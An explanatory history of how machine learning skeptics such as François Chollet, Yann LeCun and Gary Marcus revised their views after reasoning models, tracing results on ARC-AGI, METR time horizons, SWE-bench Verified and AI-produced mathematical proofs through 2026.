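# How skeptical machine learning practitioners revised their views after the reasoning models of 2024

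## Who were the skeptics, and what had they predicted before September 2024?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then tuned to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on such models. Over the next two years, the leading AI companies improved their LLMs largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Many people in the industry expected this to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most intellectual work. Several well-known machine learning researchers said publicly that it would not. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, meaning an LLM further trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. Its results were directly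 relevant to those researchers' claims, so the wording and dates of the claims matter.

AGI has no settled definition. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", in a quote reported by the radio programme Science Friday. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt that their field had narrowed to projects like the chess computer Deep Blue. Mitchell wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that many AI practitioners understand intelligence very differently from people who study human and animal minds, and that people in the field still argue over whether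 AGI is a coherent concept.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition. A system that did every existing office job from stored knowledge would come close to meeting Hassabis's standard. But it would fail the standard of François Chollet, the researcher who wrote the deep learning library Keras, because he defines general intelligence as the ability to master any new skill quickly from very little data.

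A capability skeptic holds that current methods cannot reach AGI, or that AGI is much further off than the leading laboratories say. A prominent advocate of the opposing view in mid-2024 was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's notice of a talk he gave there, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), sets out his reasoning. In four years OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities (GPT-2) to those of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4). Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and developers were also learning to turn chatbots into agents. He expected another jump of the same size if all this continued. In *AGI by 2027?*, Gary Marcus disputed the comparison with a high-schooler but did not address the trends. He wrote that GPT-4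 did some things better than a high-schooler and some worse, and very few of them reliably.

### Who counts as a skeptic

The skeptics who matter most for this history build or study machine learning systems and had publicly doubted that LLMs would lead to AGI. Chollet worked at Google in 2024 and had designed a puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI, to resist memorization. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on LLMs. Subbarao Kambhampati leads an automated planning group at Arizona State University. Mitchell studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. This history also includes Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team; Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning; and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

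Marcus is a borderline case. He is a cognitive scientist, and most of his writing about LLMs is commentary. But he also founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, according to the World Science Festival. He is also useful to include because, unlike most of the others, he attached dates to his doubts. Mike Knoop is another borderline case. He co-founded the software company Zapier, gave up his executive role there to do AI research, and in June 2024 launched with Chollet a prize of more than $1 million for progress on ARC-AGI.

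### What they said LLMs could not do

Chollet, Kambhampati and LeCun all thought that an LLM retrieves and blends what it has stored, and that it fails on problems the stored material doesn't cover.

Chollet gave his version on 11 June 2024, the day the prize opened, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He distinguished two activities that people call reasoning. One is recognising a problem's type, recalling a method for it and filling in the new values. The other is assembling a method on the spot when the solver has none. He held that LLMs did only the first. In his example, the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same.

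An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of symbols, and the solver must infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* reported that the best AI score in June 2024 was 34%, while most people scored 84%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. Knoop expected the benchmark to take years to solve.

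Chollet also said beforehand what would change his mind, which few skeptics did. He wanted to see many cases of a model adapting on the fly to a task that was new relative to its training data. He agreed that a score of 80% on ARC-AGI would "quite possibly" mean the field was on track for AGI, but not if the model had got there by training on millions of similar puzzles. He said ordinary LLMs lacked this kind of adaptation because they are frozen while they answer and learn nothing from the problem. The best language-model entry on ARC-AGI at the time, by Jack Cole, briefly retrained a small model on each test puzzle, and Chollet said such a system scored 1 or 2% without this step.

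Kambhampati's group had the most measurements. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported tests on problems like those in international planning competitions, with software checking each answer. On average only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Newer models did better on Blocksworld, a standard exercise in finding the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems with no worked example in the prompt.

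The researchers then gave the actions and objects misleading names, which doesn't change the logic of the problems or affect conventional planning software. Claude 3 Opus now solved none of the 600 problems, and GPT-4 solved one. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign that LLMs recall plans approximately rather than work them out. Misleading names might confuse a person too, so the result is better evidence that the models relied on familiar wording than that they couldn't plan at all. Still, a drop from 59% to zero is hard to reconcile with a general planning skill.

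They also doubted that an LLM could check its own work. In graph colouring, where the solver must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, GPT-4 was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it passed over correct colourings it had already produced. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that LLMs could not improve themselves by writing plans, criticising them and training on those that passed. They made an exception for systems in which outside software checks the plans, and wrote that plans that passed such a check would make better training material. This exception is important for judging their views later, because answers can be checked automatically in mathematics and programming, the fields where reasoning models first improved most.

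LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that LLMs did not understand the physical world, could not really reason, and could not plan anything beyond what they had been trained on. In his view, most human knowledge comes from experience of the world and is never written down. In April, The Next Web (2024) reported that he called the LLM "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence. He told TIME that human-level AI was not just around the corner, but gave no date. In an unofficial copy of a Financial Times interview, *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, he estimates that the alternative he was working on could take ten years. That would be a timeline for his own research programme rather than a forecast that AGI arrives in 2034.

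Mitchell was more guarded than the others. In a 2023 essay, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, she asked whether LLMs' apparent reasoning came from real abstraction or from matching new problems to patterns in memorized text. She treated the question as open, and said that robust general reasoning would strengthen the case that LLMs are a step towards trustworthy general intelligence. She also does not rule out that machines could come to understand things, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, although the article concludes that humanlike understanding will probably not be based on LLMs.

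Marcus's complaint was mainly about reliability, and he backed it with bets. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered to bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. After Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, Marcus offered a second bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. The investor Damion Hankejh put up most of the stake. The second bet is weak evidence of skepticism about LLMs, because as Marcus understood the terms, he would win by naming a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. Many people who expected AGI within a few years could have taken his side.

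Marcus made riskier predictions in the same month, when he listed tasks he seriously doubted AI would be able to do by the end of 2025. These included learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, following the plot of an unseen film, writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, and cleaning an unfamiliar house. By June he had concluded that LLMs are not AGI "and (on their own) never will be" (Marcus, 2024, *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun*).

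| Person | What LLMs could not do | When AGI might come | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | Work out a method for a problem unlike those in their training data | No date given; scaling up deep learning will not get there | Patel, 11 June 2024 |
| Yann LeCun | Reason, plan beyond their training, or understand the physical world | No date given; "not just around the corner" | TIME, 26 January 2024 |
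| Gary Marcus | Work reliably, or become AGI on their own | Not by 2029 | Marcus, June 2024; Wadhwa and Marcus, 3 June 2022 |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Produce or verify plans without outside help | None found | Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Possibly reason at all, as opposed to matching memorized patterns; an open question | None found; the term has no agreed meaning | *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, 2023; Mitchell, 21 March 2024 |

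Ng, Sutton, Narayanan and Kapoor have no row in the table because their positions in mid-2024 have not yet been established, though they may have stated them publicly.

The column of dates is nearly empty because most of these people had made claims about a type of system without predicting when AGI would arrive. Later results could therefore show an LLM doing something they had ruled out without contradicting any AGI date they had given. For the same reason, the table does not support the claim that the skeptics thought AGI was decades away.

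None of the five was skeptical of AI in general, and four of them advocated an alternative. Chollet wanted to combine deep learning with a search through possible programs, and LeCun wanted systems that learn how the world works by watching it. Marcus favoured neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. Kambhampati proposed keeping the LLM as a source of ideas and testing them with separate, reliable software.

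### Five things a person can revise

A skeptic who changes position may be changing any of these:

- A date for AGI, such as the 2029 in Marcus's bet with Wadhwa.
- A claim about what a kind of system can do. If the claim carries a date or a test, it is a capability forecast. Chollet's doubt about 80% on ARC-AGI is one.
- A judgement of usefulness, meaning how much people and businesses will gain from the technology.
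- A definition, whether of AGI, of reasoning or of an LLM.
- A risk estimate, which is a stated probability, or a clear verbal judgement, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. LeCun's description of a sudden AI takeover as "preposterous" belongs here.

Marcus's list of April 2024 shows how one view can change without the others. If an AI system had written a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases by the end of 2025, Marcus would have had to give up that item. He would not have had to change his date for AGI, since he had already allowed that he might be wrong about a few items and doubted only that AI would manage all of them. His view of whether AI endangers humanity would not have changed either, because a sound legal brief is almost no evidence on that question.

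Skeptics who agreed that LLMs would not lead to AGI still disagreed about how useful they would be. Chollet told Patel that scaling up deep learning would keep bringing benefits but would not lead to AGI. LeCun took the same view in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he said that a whole ecosystem of applications could grow up around LLMs. Marcus agreed with both of them about AGI but disagreed about the market. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, published on 28 July 2024, he predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out", though without disappearing completely. Booming sales of LLM products would therefore count against Marcus's forecast but not against Chollet's or LeCun's.

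Chollet made one falsifiable forecast about work, that there would be more software engineers in five years than in 2024. He said that if LLMs could really develop software for unfamiliar problems, nobody would need software engineers any more. The number of engineers is a poor test of whether LLMs can do this, however, because employment also depends on demand for software and could rise even if he was wrong about the models.

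Definitions cause the most confusion, because a changed definition can look like a changed date. For example, Marcus reported in his essay on the "retrenchment" that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had long predicted AGI by 2029, had moved the date to 2032 and had seemingly replaced general intelligence with top-class poetry as the standard. Kurzweil wrote to him on 22 June 2024 to say that he had done neither. He still expected AGI by 2029, and still meant by it an AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He said that matching the best human poets might take longer because it was a higher bar. Marcus published the correction at the top of his essay and conceded that it somewhat undermined his thesis.

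The definition of an LLM needs the same care. New Savanna's *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025) quotes a 2025 *Science* article in which Mitchell describes a reasoning model as a system built on top of an ordinary LLM, which first learns to predict the next word or part of a word and then goes through further training. Someone who said in June 2024 that "LLMs cannot plan" could respond to a reasoning model that plans by admitting the error, or by saying that the extra training had made it a different kind of system and that the old claim still held for the old kind. The second response is fair if the person had described the missing ingredient beforehand, as Chollet had in part, but much less convincing if they drew the distinction only after the result.

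The date of a statement also matters. On 3 October 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet had said this to Patel in June 2024, three months before o1, so the reprint does not show that he still holds this view. Similarly, if a skeptic made a claim in 2024 and no later statement on the point can be found, that person's present view is unknown. It would be wrong to assume either that they held firm or that the new results changed their mind.

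## What did the new systems do that skeptics had said language models could not?

Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, receive extra training and use more computation on each question than earlier LLMs. Chollet and Kambhampati had criticized models that answer from stored knowledge in a single pass, so how the new models get their answers matters as well as how many they get right.

### How developers train a reasoning model

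Reinforcement learning rewards an LLM for being right. Suppose a problem asks how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 6 or by 8. The model writes out many attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Some add the sixteen multiples of 6 to the twelve multiples of 8 and answer 28. Others subtract the four numbers that appear in both lists and answer 24, which is right. A program compares each answer with the key. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed ones less probable.

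Developers repeat this over large collections of problems, without having to show the model a solution. The model succeeds more often when it checks a step or abandons a bad approach, so training makes those habits more common. The method suits mathematics and programming, where software can compare answers or run tests. It is harder to apply to a business plan, which has no answer key. Faulty steps that happen to end in the right answer also earn the full reward, which is one reason researchers still argue over whether the written steps amount to reasoning.

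Writing more steps helps because an LLM does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A twenty-step calculation does not fit into the computation for one token. If the model writes down each intermediate result, it can read that result back and do one step at a time. It can also detect a contradiction and start again.

Running the model several times on the same question can raise accuracy further. If one attempt succeeds 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This is only useful if something can pick out the correct attempt, as tests often can in programming. Elsewhere the software can take the most common answer, which works when the wrong answers are scattered and the right one recurs. If the model keeps making the same mistake, extra attempts make the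 wrong answer look more certain.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent puts such a model in a loop. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it a task and a list of tools for actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. To fix a bug, the model might first output a command to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the error message to the model's input. The model then uses the tools to open the file named in the message, change a line and run the tests again. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

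A failed test gives a coding agent information from outside the model. The agent is thus close to the pairing of an LLM with an outside checker that Kambhampati's group had recommended, and its success doesn't show that an LLM can verify its own work unaided. Tests also cover only the cases their writers thought of, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### Unfamiliar puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

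The invented puzzle below uses the ARC-AGI-1 format. G marks a green cell, Y a yellow cell and a dot an empty cell.

```
Example 1, before    Example 1, after
. . . . .            . . . . .
. G G G .            . G G G .
. G . G .            . G Y G .
. G G G .            . G G G .
. . . . .            . . . . .
```

Example 2, before    Example 2, after
G G G . . . .        G G G . . . .
G . G . G G G        G Y G . G G G
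G G G . G . G        G G G . G . G
. . . . G . G        . . . . G . G
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .

Test grid
G G G G . G G .
G . . G . G . .
G G G G . G G .
```

Both examples fit the rule that empty cells completely enclosed by green turn yellow. The first example alone would also fit a rule that turns the middle cell of the grid yellow, but in the second example the middle cell stays empty. A rule that colours every empty cell with green on its left and right fails too, because the shape on the right of the second example has such cells, and they stay empty because the shape is open at the bottom. In the test grid, the two cells inside the rectangle turn yellow, and the shape on the right, which has a gap in its side, stays as it is.

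A model that answers in one pass has to produce the finished grid without trying out any rule, whereas a reasoning model can write down a candidate rule, test it against the second example and drop it if it fails. Chollet guessed that o3, the OpenAI model that followed o1, searched among possible chains of thought in roughly this way.

The table lists the main scores on the three versions of the benchmark. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the other named models are OpenAI's.

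| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Leading score | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | Leading score in OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
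| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The o3 result was the first serious evidence against a skeptic's stated forecast. In June 2024 Chollet had doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC-AGI within a year, and o3 passed that mark in six months. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the higher of o3's two scores took about 172 times as much computation as the lower. Using the prices of a later OpenAI model, ARC Prize estimated the cost at about $26 a puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher, compared with about $5 for a person.

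OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The scored puzzles were different and not public, so the model could not have simply recalled their answers, but it could have learned what kinds of rule the designers liked. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much it had helped. Chollet had said beforehand that a high score would not count if it came from training on millions of similar puzzles. The public training set holds only a few hundred, but OpenAI gave no further details of how it had used them.

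Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles evidently didn't require much adaptation. According to ARC Prize, simple programs that tried rules by brute force had reached up to 50% years earlier, and by December 2024 a combination of small competition entries could score 81% on a private set. But the test had the same weakness when GPT-4o scored 5%, so that weakness can't explain the jump from GPT-4o to o3. Even with the larger budget, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, including some that people find easy.

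ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but combined more rules in each puzzle and, according to ARC Prize, demanded deeper abstraction. The fall from 87.5% to 3.0% does not clearly show that o3's first result was narrow, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. Fourteen months later, scores on ARC-AGI-2 were above 90%. A company reported the 95.0% score itself, but the July score was already nearly as high.

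### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. Scores compare the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, which ARC Prize derived from tests on about 500 members of the public. A player who finishes every game but takes more actions than the baseline therefore scores below 100%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

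The model's two scores on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ because the two harnesses let it remember different things. OpenAI had found this problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With both changes, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

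ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses, as it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read, and it uses compaction, but it contains no hints about the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

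The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since all of them face the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The higher score is arguably more relevant to whether a language-based system can learn an unfamiliar game at all, because people who play these games aren't made to forget their reasoning after each move. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, against an official 30.16%. That is a vendor's test of its own product, but it suggests that a lack of memory was limiting more than one company's models.

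Extra reasoning can also make a large difference. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum, although it broke the pattern by scoring 35.2% with effort set to "none". With the Provider Adapter, it scored above 96% at every setting.

In a third set-up, the PRO-LONG harness, Astra worked like a coding agent, writing and running code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint work of the model and its software.

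Marcus's list of tasks he doubted AI would do by the end of 2025 included learning new video games. The score of 0.50% in March 2026 is consistent with that doubt, although the harness makes the score hard to interpret. By September 2026 a model could learn simple games of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is still a restricted setting, with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize called Astra a major advance but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

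### Longer programming jobs

Puzzle scores are weak evidence of whether a model can do a day's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

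METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes. In that data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but growth remained steep. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

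METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires enough long tasks that the model fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks available, the results establish only a lower limit, and a few successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours. The figure for Mythos Preview therefore does not show the upper limit of its abilities. New tasks of that length are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on them.

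With a horizon of 16 hours, the model fails about as often as it succeeds on tasks of that length, so a company cannot hand it two days of work and expect it back finished. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which much office work lacks. Still, LeCun and Kambhampati had said that LLMs could not plan, and a model must maintain some kind of plan to finish a job of several hours. The result doesn't show whether the plan comes from the model alone or depends on constant corrections from tools and tests.

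SWE-bench Verified, for a time the most quoted measure of coding ability, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems when OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and by late 2025 the best models solved about four fifths.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Its staff had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem properly might score no more than about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and familiar problems raise them, so small differences between models near the top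 of the table meant little. The rise from a third to four fifths is too large for faulty tests to explain, but nobody knows exactly how much of it came from models having seen the answers.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematical proofs are the least ambiguous evidence of the period, because software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, the most widely used of which is Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

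At the start of 2026, AI systems still had uneven results on research problems. Scientific American described lukewarm results in First Proof, a set of problems that mathematicians had set for AI models, and quoted one mathematician who had expected two or three correct solutions from public models. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

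In August OpenAI followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent under $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, as Scientific American reported. The proofs could still be correct, but the finding weakened OpenAI's claim that nobody had made progress on these problems for a decade.

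The autumn's results concerned much harder problems. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Whether they can is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million each. In OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, a group of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

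Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and drawn on their work, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the proof may be just as sound, but it would be weaker evidence that the agents came up with the approach themselves.

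On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Many results came with Lean proofs, but some of the papers are so badly written that specialists cannot follow them. The three withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate, because few people can have read the rest closely by then.

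On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results, including a proof by its models of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Kakeya conjecture concerns rotating a needle in a small space, and the hypothesis is a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. A group that includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis was to verify the disproof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

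The third claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics and is the subject of another of the Clay institute's problems. On 10 November a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied that the theory has a sound mathematical basis. The committee had checked that the Lean code addressed the right question, but its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the proof covers only the first half of the problem.

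The most famous result, and the best verified, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its average. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one. Several separately written checkers accepted every step.

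People do not yet understand the proof. Even Alpöge does not follow all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Clay institute will not consider awarding the prize until the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and it has been generally accepted. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked that result.

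The Riemann proof surprised many people who were not skeptics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay institute's problems would be solved by the end of the year. A new proof of a problem that had been open for 167 years is hard to describe as the retrieval of a stored solution. Alpöge steered Claude's research for about six weeks, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

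Mathematics also gives reinforcement learning its clearest signal, and a checker can reject every bad attempt. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. None of these proofs, puzzles or programming tasks tests LeCun's claim that LLMs don't understand the physical world, or Marcus's doubt that an AI could clean an unfamiliar house.

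## Why did François Chollet bring his AGI forecast forward?

In August 2025, Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that his estimate for AGI had gone from "ten years-ish" a year earlier to "five-ish". His reason was that AI systems had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems while working on them. In 2024 he had said that LLMs could not do this. He did not accept that the companies scaling up LLMs had been right all along.

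### Skill and intelligence

His forecasts concern AGI in his own sense, which goes back to a definition he published five years before o1. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that AI researchers kept comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games. A developer can get a high score on a known task by supplying enough training data or enough built-in rules, and the score then says little about how the system would do on anything else. He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is:

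intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalization ÷ (priors + experience), averaged over a range of tasks

Priors are what the system knows before it encounters the task, and experience is what it sees of the task while learning. A task is more difficult the less it resembles that experience. If two systems reach the same score, one after three examples and the other after three million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. ARC-AGI is based on this definition, so each puzzle comes with only a few examples and assumes only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and symmetry, which he thinks people have by age four.

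Some researchers think Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, doubts that the definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may tie general intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle that the benchmark measures skill at those puzzles.

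In the June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet applied the definition to LLMs. If an LLM only fetches stored methods, which he called programs, a larger model has more of them and becomes more skilled without becoming more intelligent. Patel raised a difficult counterexample. Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a grammar book and a dictionary for it. Chollet replied that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its training data. That reply is hard to test, because one could say the same of almost any success. ARC-AGI gave him stronger evidence, since LLMs still failed its puzzles and children found them easy.

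Chollet thought LLMs lacked a way to assemble a new program for a new problem. He expected the solution to be mainly a search through possible programs, with neural networks suggesting where to look. Patel told him that people who were optimistic about LLMs also believed something was missing, but expected to add it within a couple of years by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet called this an empirical question, though his intuition was that the missing piece was "the very hard and unobvious part". Three months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained in roughly the way Patel described.

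### From o3 to "five-ish"

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 5 December 2024) described ARC-AGI as unbeaten after five years and as the most important unsolved benchmark in AI. Fifteen days later, Chollet announced o3's scores. In his article for ARC Prize, he called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and that everyone would have to update their intuitions about what AI could do.

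Chollet's explanation kept most of his earlier theory. LLMs already had the stored pieces, he wrote, but could not recombine them into a new program when they met a new task, and OpenAI's o-series models could. He thought the chain of thought was itself that program, written in ordinary language instead of code. He saw two weaknesses in this approach. Nobody can run such a program to test it, so a model has to judge it, and may judge badly when the task is unfamiliar. He also believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. He said he was speculating about o3's mechanism, because OpenAI had not disclosed it.

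In a post on 6 January 2025, which Willison reproduces, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI-1 had been a very simple test and that passing it showed little about how close a system was to human intelligence. But he also wrote that a system that passed had "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems that stored knowledge doesn't cover. Eleven months earlier he had described LLMs as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that worked by memorization and interpolation. Crediting a system with even a little fluid intelligence was a large concession on the point he had argued about most.

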